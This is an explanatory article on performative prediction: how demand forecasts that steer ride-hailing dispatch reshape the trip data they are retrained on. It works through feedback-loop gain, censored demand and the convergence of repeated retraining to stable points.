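# Feedback loops when one AI agent's predictions steer another agent's actions

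## How a forecast can change the data it is later judged on

Performative prediction occurs when a person or program acts on a forecast and the action changes the outcome being forecast. If the forecaster then learns from the results, its training data includes the effects of its own past forecasts, and forecasting and acting form a feedback loop.

Ride-hailing is a simple example. A platform such as Uber divides a city into zones, and a model forecasts how many people will request a ride in each zone over the next half hour. A dispatch program then sends logged-in drivers who have no passenger towards zones where a shortage is forecast. This allows some trips that would otherwise have failed for lack of a car, but also causes some trips to fail in the zones the drivers left. The platform stores the trip records and, some weeks later, retrains the model on them.

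The loop has three parts: the forecaster, the downstream agent, and the recorded data. The forecaster is the model whose predictions others act on. The downstream agent is whatever acts on those predictions, which here is a dispatch algorithm but elsewhere may be an AI agent or a human driver. Its actions shape the recorded data before the forecaster is trained on it. Retraining means fitting the forecaster again on data produced while its last version was in use.

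### From forecast to trip record

Moving idle cars between zones is called repositioning, or rebalancing. *Predictive Vehicle Repositioning for On-Demand Ride-Pooling Services* (2023) lists the usual steps: forecast demand by zone, work out what a car sent to each zone would earn or how many cars the zone needs, then assign particular idle cars. The later steps take the forecast as given. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulates Manhattan with 500 drivers and 29 zones. In its forecast-based policy, the optimiser cannot schedule more passenger trips between two zones than the forecaster predicts. A zone with a low forecast therefore has a low expected commission and attracts few cars, however many people are waiting there.

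What the platform can record then depends on where the cars went. In carsharing, where customers pick up parked cars, recorded demand at a location is the smaller of the number of cars people want and the number present (Jiang, Sun and Shen, 2025, *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data*). If 15 people want a car and 10 cars are there, recorded demand is 10. If a higher forecast had brought 14 cars, recorded demand would be 14, from the same 15 people. Demand that goes unrecorded because there was no supply to meet it is called censored demand. The operator cannot measure full demand by oversupplying every location for a week, because the fleet is fixed and a car sent to one place is missing from another.

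Ride-hailing platforms can measure unmet demand somewhat better, since the app can log a request that no driver serves. Wang and Fielbaum count a request as lost when no available driver can reach the passenger within a maximum waiting time, or when a set number of drivers have refused it. A forecaster trained only on completed trips misses these lost requests, while one trained on all requests includes them. Both miss people who open the app but don't request a ride because of the wait or the price.

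A forecast that brings extra drivers to a zone can also lower the surge there, which is a temporary rise in fares where riders outnumber available drivers. A lower surge reduces both the fares drivers earn and the number of riders the price puts off. Uber describes surge as drawing drivers in and shifting some riders' demand. In Wang and Fielbaum's model, it can at most double the base fare.

A platform can also show drivers the forecast and let them decide where to go. It usually does this with a heatmap, a city map coloured by how good each area looks for a driver. *Enhancing Uber's Guidance Heatmap with Deep Probabilistic Models* (Yu, Ghulati and Eser, 2025) describes a version that forecasts earnings per hour for small hexagonal areas and updates every ten minutes. The agent acting on the forecast is then the driver, or an AI assistant that reads the map for the driver.

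Uber's *Forecasting Models to Improve Driver Availability at Airports* describes two models whose forecasts can influence drivers. One predicts the shortage of drivers at an airport in five-minute steps over the next half hour and passes the forecast to a separate "Driver Summoning service", still in development at the time, which calls in nearby drivers. The other predicts airport earnings and displays them in the driver's app. Its inputs include what drivers earned there at the same time of the week over the past four weeks. Once the display has been running for a month, those past earnings partly reflect drivers' responses to it, so the model's forecasts affect its later inputs even without retraining. Uber does not estimate the size of this effect, which may well be small compared with the swings caused by flight arrivals.

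### Ordinary drift and drift the model causes

Models go stale when the data changes, which engineers call drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates two sources of drift. Exogenous drift comes from outside the model. For example, an ageing population changes the patients a hospital's readmission model has to score, whether or not the hospital uses the model. Endogenous drift comes from the model's own use. If a high-risk score prompts the hospital to arrange follow-up care and the care prevents the readmission, the old relation between the patient's features and the outcome no longer holds.

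For the ride-hailing platform, a change in the trip records is exogenous if it would have happened even if nobody had acted on the forecast, as when a new stadium opens. It is endogenous if it happened because dispatch sent cars where the forecast predicted demand. The distinction matters because the standard remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh data. After the stadium opens, retraining brings the forecaster up to date. In the loop, each new version of the forecaster leads dispatch to send drivers somewhere slightly different, which changes the records that the next version is trained on, so retraining is itself one of the causes of the drift. Real platforms have both kinds of drift at once, and a chart of rising forecast error looks much the same for either.

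### Forecasts that people react to

Social scientists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome it predicted. According to *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning never ends. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave one half of the problem its lasting name. He describes a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour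 that it is failing, and contrasts it with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction alters. A footnote covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it coming true.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, answered Morgenstern's pessimism by showing mathematically that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. If ŷ is the published forecast and R(ŷ) is the outcome after people have reacted, the forecast is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ). A vote share, for example, lies between 0 and 1, so the outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. If R has no jumps, there must be at least one forecast from 0 to 1 that equals the outcome it produces.

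That proves a correct public forecast exists, but not that the forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Existence is also not guaranteed in richer settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a market model with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

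Machine learning came to the problem late because its standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that no model can affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first released in 2020, dropped that assumption. It also changed the practical question, because a forecaster that can retrain does not need to know R in advance. It can publish a forecast, record what happens and fit again, and may eventually reach a forecast that still fits the data it influences. Whether it does depends on conditions that require a separate calculation.

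### The distribution map, the stable point and the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Each record z has features and an outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts that record. Ordinary learning picks the θ with the lowest average loss on one fixed distribution of records. In their framework, the distribution depends on the model in use. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of records that appear when model θ is deployed and others act on its predictions. For the ride-hailing platform, D(θ) describes the trips the city would log if θ's forecasts were guiding the drivers.

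The natural score for a model is then its average loss on the data its own use produces, which the paper calls performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here E means the average. The parameter θ affects both the predictions and the data, so changing it can lower the score either by making the model better at predicting the records or by producing records that are easier to predict.

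Retraining ignores the second route. At round t the platform collects records from D(θₜ) and chooses the next model as the best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

The paper's name for this procedure is repeated risk minimization. If it settles, it settles at a stable point, a model θ_PS that is already the best fit to the data its own use produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

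Retraining at a stable point returns the same model. The performative optimum, θ_PO, is the model with the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The two definitions differ only in the argument of D. In the definition of the stable point, the data distribution stays fixed as θ varies, whereas in the definition of the optimum it changes with θ. The two points coincide when D does not depend on θ, but in general they differ.

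Stable points and optima also differ in how easy they are to recognise. A platform can check for stability by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether another model fits that data better. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, confirming an optimum would require knowing what data every other model would have produced, which the current records do not contain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data do not contradict the model, though a better one may exist.

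In its basic version, the map D(θ) assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, and that nothing except the model's deployment changes the data. On a real platform, both assumptions can fail. Drivers who learn over months to distrust a heatmap break the first, and the new stadium breaks the second. D(θ) also depends on the forecaster's downstream agent, although the notation doesn't show this, so a platform that rewrites its dispatch program gets a new map even if it never touches the forecaster. A model that was stable under the old dispatch rules may not be stable under the new ones.

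### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a visible feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The forecaster announces a chance of heads of ½ + θX, and training has to choose θ. The true chance of heads is

½ + μX + εθX.

The number μ measures how informative the feature is about the coin flip when nobody makes a forecast, and ε measures how strongly the announced forecast shifts the coin's chance of heads towards it. The loss is the squared difference between the announced chance of heads and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

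Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and consider tosses with X = +1; those with X = −1 are the mirror image. Before any forecast is in use, such a toss comes up heads 70% of the time. Ordinary learning on those tosses gives θ = μ = 0.20, and the forecaster announces 70%. But the announcement adds εθ = 0.04 to the chance of heads, so heads come up 74% of the time and the forecast is now too low. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.24, which raises the true chance again, to 74.8%. The corrections shrink, and they stop where the announced lean equals the actual one:

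θ = μ + εθ, so θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

At that point the forecaster announces 75% and heads come up 75% of the time.

For the optimum, the coin's response has to go into the loss before the search for the best θ begins. The average squared error of model θ on the tosses it induces works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is smallest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

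| Model | θ | Announced chance of heads (X = +1) | True chance once announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70% | 74% |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| Performative optimum | 0.33 | 83% | 77% |

The lowest average error, in the last row, belongs to a model that overstates the chance of heads by more than six percentage points, while the stable model gets it exactly right. The first model's error is lower because its bolder announcement makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining will not lead to this model. Starting from θ = 0.33, it would fit the observed tosses and lower θ to about 0.27, then eventually to 0.25.

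## Finding out whether the loop corrects or reinforces the forecast

In the coin example, the forecast moved the outcome closer to itself. On a ride-hailing platform, a forecast can move the outcome closer or further away, so the first step in judging a system is to write down which quantity the platform records and how the downstream agent's action changes it. A loop is self-fulfilling if raising the forecast raises the next recorded outcome, and self-negating if raising the forecast lowers it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes online recommendations as self-fulfilling, because users click on what the model ranks highly, and traffic predictions as self-negating, because drivers jam the recommended route. In Hardt's model, the average outcome equals β times the forecast plus a term that does not depend on the forecaster. β is the loop gain, which is positive for a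 self-fulfilling loop and negative for a self-negating one.

### The same drivers, different records

If a higher forecast for a zone makes dispatch send more drivers there, whether the loop corrects or reinforces the forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster predicts.

| Recorded quantity | Effect of extra drivers | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Lost requests, or shortage of drivers | Lowers it | Self-negating |
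| Completed trips | Raises it, as long as some riders lack a car | Self-fulfilling |
| All ride requests, served or not | Small; may raise it if waits or fares fall | Weak |
| App openings and fare searches | Close to none in the short run | Close to none |
| Earnings per driver-hour | Lowers it once drivers compete for riders | Self-negating |

According to an early Uber post on forecasting, one purpose of directing drivers to busy areas in advance is to increase their number of trips. If the platform scores its forecaster on completed trips, every trip made possible by sending drivers there also makes the forecast look more accurate.

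The loop's sign is the product of two others: whether a higher forecast leads to more or less of the action, and whether more of the action raises or lowers the recorded outcome. *We'll remind you to book a ride in advance*, from the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, describes a system that forecasts, up to six hours ahead, the share of requests that will end in a completed ride. Where the forecast dips, the system sends passengers a notification suggesting an advance booking, so a higher forecast means fewer notifications. If the notifications help people get rides, fewer of them means a lower completed share, and the loop is self-negating.

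Acting on a forecast of ride requests leaves the requests nearly unaffected only if the action doesn't affect riders. *Enhancing Ride-Hailing Forecasting at DiDi with Multi-View Geospatial Representation Learning* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts of ride requests and drivers' hours in 392 Chinese counties. DiDi uses these forecasts in pricing and in allocating discounts to riders. Offering a discount in counties with low forecasts would push requests above the forecasts, while offering it in counties with high forecasts would help those forecasts come true.

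A surge fare puts riders off but draws drivers in, so it can raise or lower the number of completed trips. To measure demand, Grab merges the fare checks and booking attempts that belong to one intended trip, instead of counting every fare check or only bookings. This choice affects the loop because riders first check the fare before they know the price and book after they know it. At the American delivery company DoorDash, higher pay for drivers at busy times does not change what customers pay, according to Sajin (2021), in *Managing Supply and Demand Balance Through Machine Learning*, so it does not put customers off by raising their prices.

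Engineers call self-fulfilling loops positive feedback and self-negating loops negative feedback. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that other fields use "negative feedback loop" for any loop with bad results. They also note that negative feedback in the engineers' sense does not guarantee stability.

### How missing drivers become missing demand

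Suppose 100 people in each of two zones, A and B, want a ride during the same half hour every morning. The platform has 160 drivers, each of whom can serve one rider in that time, and 100 always log on in A and 60 in B. It therefore completes 100 trips in A and 60 in B. A forecaster trained on completed trips predicts the same numbers, and a dispatch program that divides drivers in proportion to the forecasts leaves them where they are. The next morning's records match the forecasts exactly, even though 40 people in B go without a ride. The citywide total doesn't reveal the imbalance, because an even split of 80 drivers per zone would also produce 160 trips.

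A faulty forecast would also lead to trip counts that match it. If a bug changed the forecasts to 90 and 70, dispatch would move ten drivers to B, and the platform would record 90 and 70 trips. Retraining does not tend to move either pair of forecasts towards equality.

Suppose the forecaster now predicts lost requests. On the first morning, A loses none and B loses 40. Dispatch then moves half the difference, 20 drivers, from A to B, and each zone loses 20 requests. Dispatch's response to the forecast of a larger shortage in B has made that forecast false. If the platform retrains only on data from the morning when drivers were moved, the forecaster predicts no difference between the zones, dispatch leaves drivers where they log on, and B loses 40 requests again. Whether such swings die out depends on the size of the gain, which must be calculated separately.

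With completed trips as the target, the shortfall in B persists but does not grow. It can grow when demand varies from day to day and dispatch withdraws drivers as the forecast falls. Suppose that 80 people in a zone want a ride on half the days and 120 on the others, so that average demand is 100:

1. The forecaster predicts 100 and dispatch sends 100 drivers. The platform records 80 trips on quiet days and 100 on busy days, an average of 90.
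2. The retrained forecaster predicts 90, and dispatch sends 90 drivers. Recorded trips now average 85.
3. The next forecast is 85, and the average falls to 82.5.

The records show full demand on quiet days but cap it at the number of drivers on busy days, so each average is lower than the last forecast. The forecast therefore falls towards the demand on the quietest day, which may be zero.

Inventory researchers call this a spiral-down. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing, towards an enhanced demand planning* (2024) reproduces it with retail data, in a simulated shop whose stock depends on the forecast. Two forecasting methods did badly in the fifth week. Standard exponential smoothing, which averages past sales with more weight on recent ones, never recovered. Its low forecast left the shop short of stock, the shop lost sales, and the lower sales produced another low forecast. This happened even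 though demand was fairly steady and the shop aimed to have enough stock in 70% of periods. The other method, which accounted for the lost sales, recovered.

*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) finds the same spiral but calls the situation unrealistic, because any inventory manager would use judgement to correct such forecasts. This argument is weaker when the downstream agent is a program, because dispatch software that follows the forecast will not correct it unless someone builds that in.

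### Estimating demand that nobody served

Ride-hailing apps can log failed requests, but many studies base their demand estimates on completed trips. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026), for example, derives its baseline demand this way and leaves out unmet demand.

Where trips are the only record, a standard remedy is to change how the fitting procedure treats periods in which supply ran out. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), which deals with airline demand, gives the rule. If Y is true demand, y the recorded number and C the capacity, a record contributes

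P(Y = y) if supply was left over, and P(Y ≥ C) if demand reached the limit.

The 60 trips in zone B would enter the fit as "at least 60", so the forecaster would not treat 60 as the demand. But the records still couldn't show whether demand was 70 or 100. Estimating that requires either data from mornings when B had drivers to spare or an assumption about the shape of the demand distribution. In the two-zone example, B never has drivers to spare, so the estimate would depend on the assumption.

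*Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) combines this approach with a flexible curve fitted over time. In one test, the researchers took a week of taxi pickups near New York's LaGuardia airport and hid some of them, using recent drop-offs as a stand-in for vacant taxis. The model then estimated the full counts. The researchers could check its estimates against the real counts, but those include only people who found a taxi, so the test cannot show how well the method estimates demand from people who never found one.

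Yang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model*, use the time that shared bikes and scooters stand before someone takes them. If bikes disappear almost as soon as they arrive, more people probably want them than the trip count shows. When demand exceeds the supply of returned bikes, their shortcut is

users arriving per hour ≈ bikes returned per hour + 1/(average standing time in hours).

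With 100 returns an hour and an average standing time of 1.5 minutes, the estimate is 100 + 40 = 140 users an hour. The formula tends to overestimate slightly.

Yang and colleagues compared their two methods with the censored Gaussian process in simulations with 100 vehicles arriving per hour. As true demand rose from 95 to 155 users an hour, the Gaussian process's average error grew from 3.3% to 6.5%, while both of their methods had average errors below 2% at 155 users an hour. The comparison somewhat favours their methods, because the simulated users and vehicles arrived at random in the way their model assumes. On real trips the true demand is unknown, so they could check only whether the standing times fitted the model, which they did at 84% of the New York bike stations tested and in 78% of the Berlin scooter zones. Ride-hailing would need a different model, because idle drivers, unlike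 parked bikes, can leave a quiet zone.

Trip records can also show demand in the wrong zone. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (Paul, 2023) models users who walk to a vehicle some distance away, so the trip appears to start where the vehicle was rather than where the person wanted it. Similarly, a rider who walks from zone B to a car in zone A would add to recorded demand in A.

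The limit on recorded demand may also change with demand. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) warns that on accommodation platforms, supply responds to the same market conditions as demand, which standard estimators for censored demand do not handle. The link is even closer in dispatch, because the forecast helps set the number of drivers, which limits how much demand can be recorded next.

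### Other places where the loop can enter

In the examples so far, the action has either changed the outcome or affected which demand gets recorded. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and sorted feedback loops into five types by which part of the system a decision affects. Their examples come mostly from lending, hiring and online recommendations, but each type has a counterpart in ride-hailing.

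An outcome loop changes the result before anyone records it. A lender that charges risky borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default, and a ride-hailing platform that sends drivers to an area with a shortage makes requests there less likely to go unserved. A model loop determines which results enter the training data. A lender observes repayment only from people who received loans, police record crime mainly where they patrol, and a ride-hailing platform observes completed trips only where it had drivers.

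Feature loops change the forecaster's inputs, such as the past earnings in Uber's airport model. Yu and colleagues report that Uber's heatmap model also uses past earnings, along with surge levels. An individual loop changes the people themselves, as when news recommendations shift a reader's opinions. In ride-hailing, a commuter might sell a car because rides have become reliable, and the effect on demand would last after dispatch changed its behaviour.

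Sampling loops change who takes part, and they may be the hardest loops to notice. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the group with less interest in the recommended item had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In zone B, people who repeatedly fail to get a ride may stop opening the app. Even a forecaster trained on app openings, which looked safe in the table, would then underestimate demand over months.

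Several loops can run at once, and one may correct the forecast while another reinforces it. Better service in B could reduce lost requests this week but increase them next year by bringing people back to the app.

### Company accounts of forecasts that set incentives

None of this matters much if nobody acts on the forecast. Engineering accounts from several companies describe forecasts directly affecting pay and prices. Levinson's *Building for Balance* divides the balancing system of the grocery delivery company Instacart into forecasting the state of the market and deciding how to respond. At Lyft, forecasts feed pricing and driver incentives, according to the speaker's profile for Xi and Brinkmann's *Real-Time Forecasting Faceoff* (2025). *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (INFORMS, 2020) describes a Lyft algorithm that generates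 incentives to position drivers before requests arrive.

Grab's pricing system calculates a sequence of fare multipliers for the next ten minutes, applies the first minute's multiplier, then collects new data and recalculates. In another post, Grab says one of its design goals is a loop that feeds the results of changes in fares, driver incentives and ride allocation back into learning.

DoorDash's account is the most detailed. Sajin imagines a Sunday evening in New York when the company expects to need 1,000 driver hours but to get only 800 without extra pay. An optimiser allocates incentives across regions and times to reduce such shortages within a budget. If the incentives bring in the missing 200 hours, the records contain 1,000 hours and no shortage. A forecaster that ignored the incentives would wrongly learn that 1,000 hours arrive without extra pay.

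DoorDash's supply model therefore includes the incentive level as an input, but past data can still mislead it. In the company's records, driver hours dropped sharply when incentives were very high. Sajin thinks bad weather and holidays probably kept drivers at home and led the system to offer higher incentives. A team that inferred the effect of incentives from this pattern would conclude that raising them reduces driver hours, when it actually increases them. He recommends using experiments or knowledge of the business to constrain what the model learns.

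An action may also do less than its designer intends. PCIJ (2024), an investigative journalism centre in the Philippines, worked with 20 researchers to collect Grab fares and found at least ten routes on which every ride carried a surge charge. Paying more did not reliably shorten the wait, according to an account by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. This casts doubt on the claim that surge pricing brings in enough drivers, but it does not show whether the loop corrects or reinforces the forecast. A shortage of drivers causes both high fares and long waits, so they can occur together even if surge pricing does attract drivers.

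### A checklist for drawing the loop

*In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) describes decision problems by listing the action, the true outcome and what the decision-maker observes. For a shop these are the quantity ordered, customers' demand, and sales together with a note of whether stock ran out. The same three entries are a good start for any forecaster and downstream agent:

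1. **Define the record.** "Demand" is too vague. "Completed trips starting in zone B between 8:00 and 8:30" is specific enough to test.
2. **Write down the action** and whether a higher forecast leads to more or less of it. Keep a log of the action too. DoorDash's order forecasters, for instance, give their models promotions as an input, as Akkoyun and Pan (2022), in *Leveraging Causal Inference to Generate Accurate Forecasts*, explain.
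3. **Compare the record with the true outcome.** If the action can limit what the system records, mark every period in which it reached that limit.
4. **Draw each path from the action to the record.** Give every step a plus or minus and multiply the signs along the path. If two paths disagree, as they can with surge fares, leave the overall sign open until someone measures it.
5. **Look for effects beyond the target**, on the forecaster's inputs, on the people who keep using the service, and on places that lose resources. Drivers sent to B have to come from somewhere.
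6. **Note how soon the record returns to the forecaster.** Grab improved its forecasts of completed requests by cutting the history they use from seven days to one. With so short a history, a notification sent today can affect tomorrow's forecast, and a week later it has dropped out of the data.

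## Calculating whether retraining settles down

The sign of a loop shows whether the next record rises or falls when the forecast rises. Whether retraining settles also depends on how far the record moves, and for a single zone the platform can calculate this by multiplying two numbers.

Suppose that a zone loses 100 ride requests an hour if dispatch sends no extra drivers. The forecaster predicts f lost requests an hour, and dispatch sends a drivers for each request in the forecast. Each of those drivers changes the number of lost requests by b. If a driver can serve two extra riders an hour, b is −2. The zone then loses

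100 + b × (a × f) = 100 + g·f, where g = a × b.

Here g is the loop gain. Retraining fits the forecaster to the new record, so the next forecast is

f(next) = 100 + g·f.

At the stable point f(next) equals f, which gives

f* = 100/(1 − g).

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to a forecast that starts somewhere else:

f(next) − f* = g × (f − f*).

Each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and the stable point by g. The gap shrinks toward zero if g is between −1 and 1. If g is negative, the forecast also switches to the opposite side of the stable point each time.

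### Four loops worked through

Extra drivers reduce lost requests, so the gain for lost requests can't be positive here. In the last two rows of the table, the forecaster predicts completed trips instead. There, 100 is the number of trips completed without extra drivers, and b is +2.

| Gain | Recorded quantity | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Lost requests | 100, 50, 75, 62.5, 68.8 | Settles at 66.7 |
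| −1.2 | Lost requests | 50, 40, 52, 37.6, 54.9 | Swings widen, then alternate between 0 and 100 |
| 0.8 | Completed trips | 100, 180, 244, 295, 336 | Climbs slowly towards 500 |
| 1.1 | Completed trips | 100, 210, 331, 464, 611 | Grows until riders or drivers run out |

In the first row, dispatch sends one driver for every four lost requests in the forecast. The forecast settles within a few rounds, with about 17 drivers serving 33 of the 100 riders. The forecaster is then accurate, but two-thirds of the shortage remains, so a stable forecast doesn't show that service is good.

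In the second row, dispatch sends six drivers for every ten lost requests in the forecast, enough to serve twelve riders. There is still a stable point, at 45.5, but each retraining makes the forecast's distance from it 20% larger. The early swings are easy to mistake for noise. Starting from 50, the forecast first reaches zero at the thirteenth retraining, more than a year into a monthly schedule. The swings stop growing there because a zone cannot lose fewer than zero requests. From then on, the forecast alternates between 0 and 100. When it is 0, dispatch sends no drivers and 100 requests are lost, so the next forecast is 100. Dispatch then sends 60 drivers and no requests are lost, so the forecast returns to 0.

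A sensible engineer might choose the boundary case, g = −1, on purpose. It occurs when dispatch sends exactly enough drivers to serve every lost request in the forecast. The next forecast is then 100 − f, so the forecast alternates forever, as in 100, 0, 100, 0 or 70, 30, 70, 30. The two zones with 160 drivers between them also had a gain of −1, because moving half the forecast difference from one zone to the other removes all of it. Their swing between 40 and 0 would therefore never die out. If dispatch had moved a quarter of the difference, the gain would have been −0.5 and the difference would have settled at about 27.

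With a gain of 0.8, the forecast of completed trips takes 20 retrainings to come within five trips of 500. The chart would appear to show demand growing steadily, but 400 of the final 500 trips depend on drivers whom the forecast brought in. The spiral-down described earlier follows a similar formula, f(next) = 40 + 0.5f, so it has a stable point at 80.

With a gain of 1.1, the formula for the stable point gives a meaningless −1,000 trips, and the forecast grows by more each round. If 800 people an hour want a ride, the forecast reaches 800 at the sixth retraining and stays there, because extra drivers no longer add trips, so the gain drops to zero. If the platform runs out of drivers first, the forecast settles at the number of trips the fleet can serve.

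The closer the gain g is to 1 or −1, the longer settling takes. Closing 99% of the gap takes 7 retrainings at a gain of 0.5, 21 at 0.8 and 90 at 0.95. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in practice people stop retraining once the updates fall below a set threshold. This rule can mislead when the gain is high and positive. At 0.95, each update covers a twentieth of the remaining distance, so a forecast that has just moved by five trips still has 95 to go.

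### The condition for larger models

A real forecaster has many parameters, and its data can shift in more ways than one number can describe. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version of the same result for this case. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β,

where ε describes the data's response to the model, and γ and β describe the loss.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues compare two sets of records using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the records have to shift for one set to become the other. The data are ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the records by at most ε. In the single zone, raising the forecast by one shifts the record by |g|, so ε = |g|.

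The loss must rise on either side of the best fit at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ, so a larger γ means a more sharply defined best model. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a record or a parameter changes by one unit. If β is large, a small shift in the data can change the fitted model a lot.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart. In outline:

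1. Deploying them produces two datasets that differ by at most ε × d.
2. At any given model, the slope of the average loss therefore differs between the datasets by at most β × ε × d.
3. The model that fits the second dataset best has slope zero there, so on the first dataset its slope is at most βεd.
4. Because the loss curves by at least γ, a model with so small a slope lies within βεd/γ of the best fit to the first dataset.

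After one retraining, the two models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which is the same as |g| < 1.

None of the three assumptions can simply be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on squared error makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Similarly, a dispatch rule that sends 50 drivers whenever the forecast is at least 50 lost requests, and none otherwise, would make the zone's forecast alternate between 100 and 0. In both cases the data jump at the threshold, so no finite ε bounds their sensitivity to the forecast.

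Another of the paper's examples has no jumps and an arbitrarily weak influence, but the loss is a straight line in the parameter, which may range from −1 to 1, so the lowest point is at one end of the range. A tiny change in the average outcome can tilt the line the other way, and the model flips between 1 and −1.

The condition guarantees convergence, but a system that fails it may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who can adjust three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Only one of the response strengths tested, ε = 0.01, met the condition. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) adapted the simulation to three groups of applicants who respond at different speeds, and retraining still converged when ε was 25. The formula assumes the worst case in every direction at once, which may never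 occur in a particular system.

The theorem also assumes that the platform sees the whole distribution of records. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that the model gets close to the stable point and stays close. That guarantee requires ε to be below half the usual limit and the number of records to grow exponentially with the number of variables in each record.

### How far the stable point is from the optimum

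Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far the stable point, θ_PS, can lie from the performative optimum, θ_PO:

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Here L is the most the loss can change when a record shifts by one unit. For the coin that responds to its forecast, with θ kept between 0 and ½, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2. The bound is therefore 0.2, while the actual distance is about 0.08.

In the single-zone example, the stable point is also the most accurate forecast. It equals the average number of lost requests, and no other forecast can do better if the random variation around that average does not depend on the forecast. The stable point and the most accurate forecast differ in the coin example because the variation there does depend on the forecast. A platform that forecasts averages may therefore lose little accuracy by settling for the stable point, though it may lose more if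 sending drivers also makes demand easier or harder to predict.

### Why strong influence is normal

The theorem works best when the model barely affects the data. Hardt argues that earlier theory treated the model's influence as an error term, whereas in real settings it is "a first-order term". He gives the example of a click that depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. These figures are invented, but dispatch provides firmer support for his argument. A platform sends drivers to change how many requests it loses, so if the gain were close to zero, dispatch would be achieving almost nothing. A dispatcher that tries to remove the whole forecast shortage has a gain of −1 by design.

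The single-zone formula is a special case of Hardt's model, in which retraining gives

f(next) = αf* + βf.

Here β is the loop gain, not the smoothness in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. The term αf*, which Hardt calls the stable signal, corresponds to the 100 lost requests, but f* itself is not the stable point. With ordinary squared error, retraining settles only if the gain is between −1 and 1. At exactly 1 no stable point exists, because each round adds the stable signal again. The two zones forecast on completed trips also had a gain of 1 but no such signal, so retraining left any pair of forecasts unchanged. Hardt's main result is that penalizing large predictions can make retraining settle even when the gain is higher, though at a different forecast.

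The formula holds separately for each kind of record the forecaster can tell apart, and the gain can differ between them. Suppose nine zones have a gain of −0.3 and a tenth has −1.3. Forecasts for the tenth zone swing more widely every round, even though the average gain, −0.4, is within the stable range. Hardt also allows the model to change how often each kind of record appears, as long as none disappears from the data.

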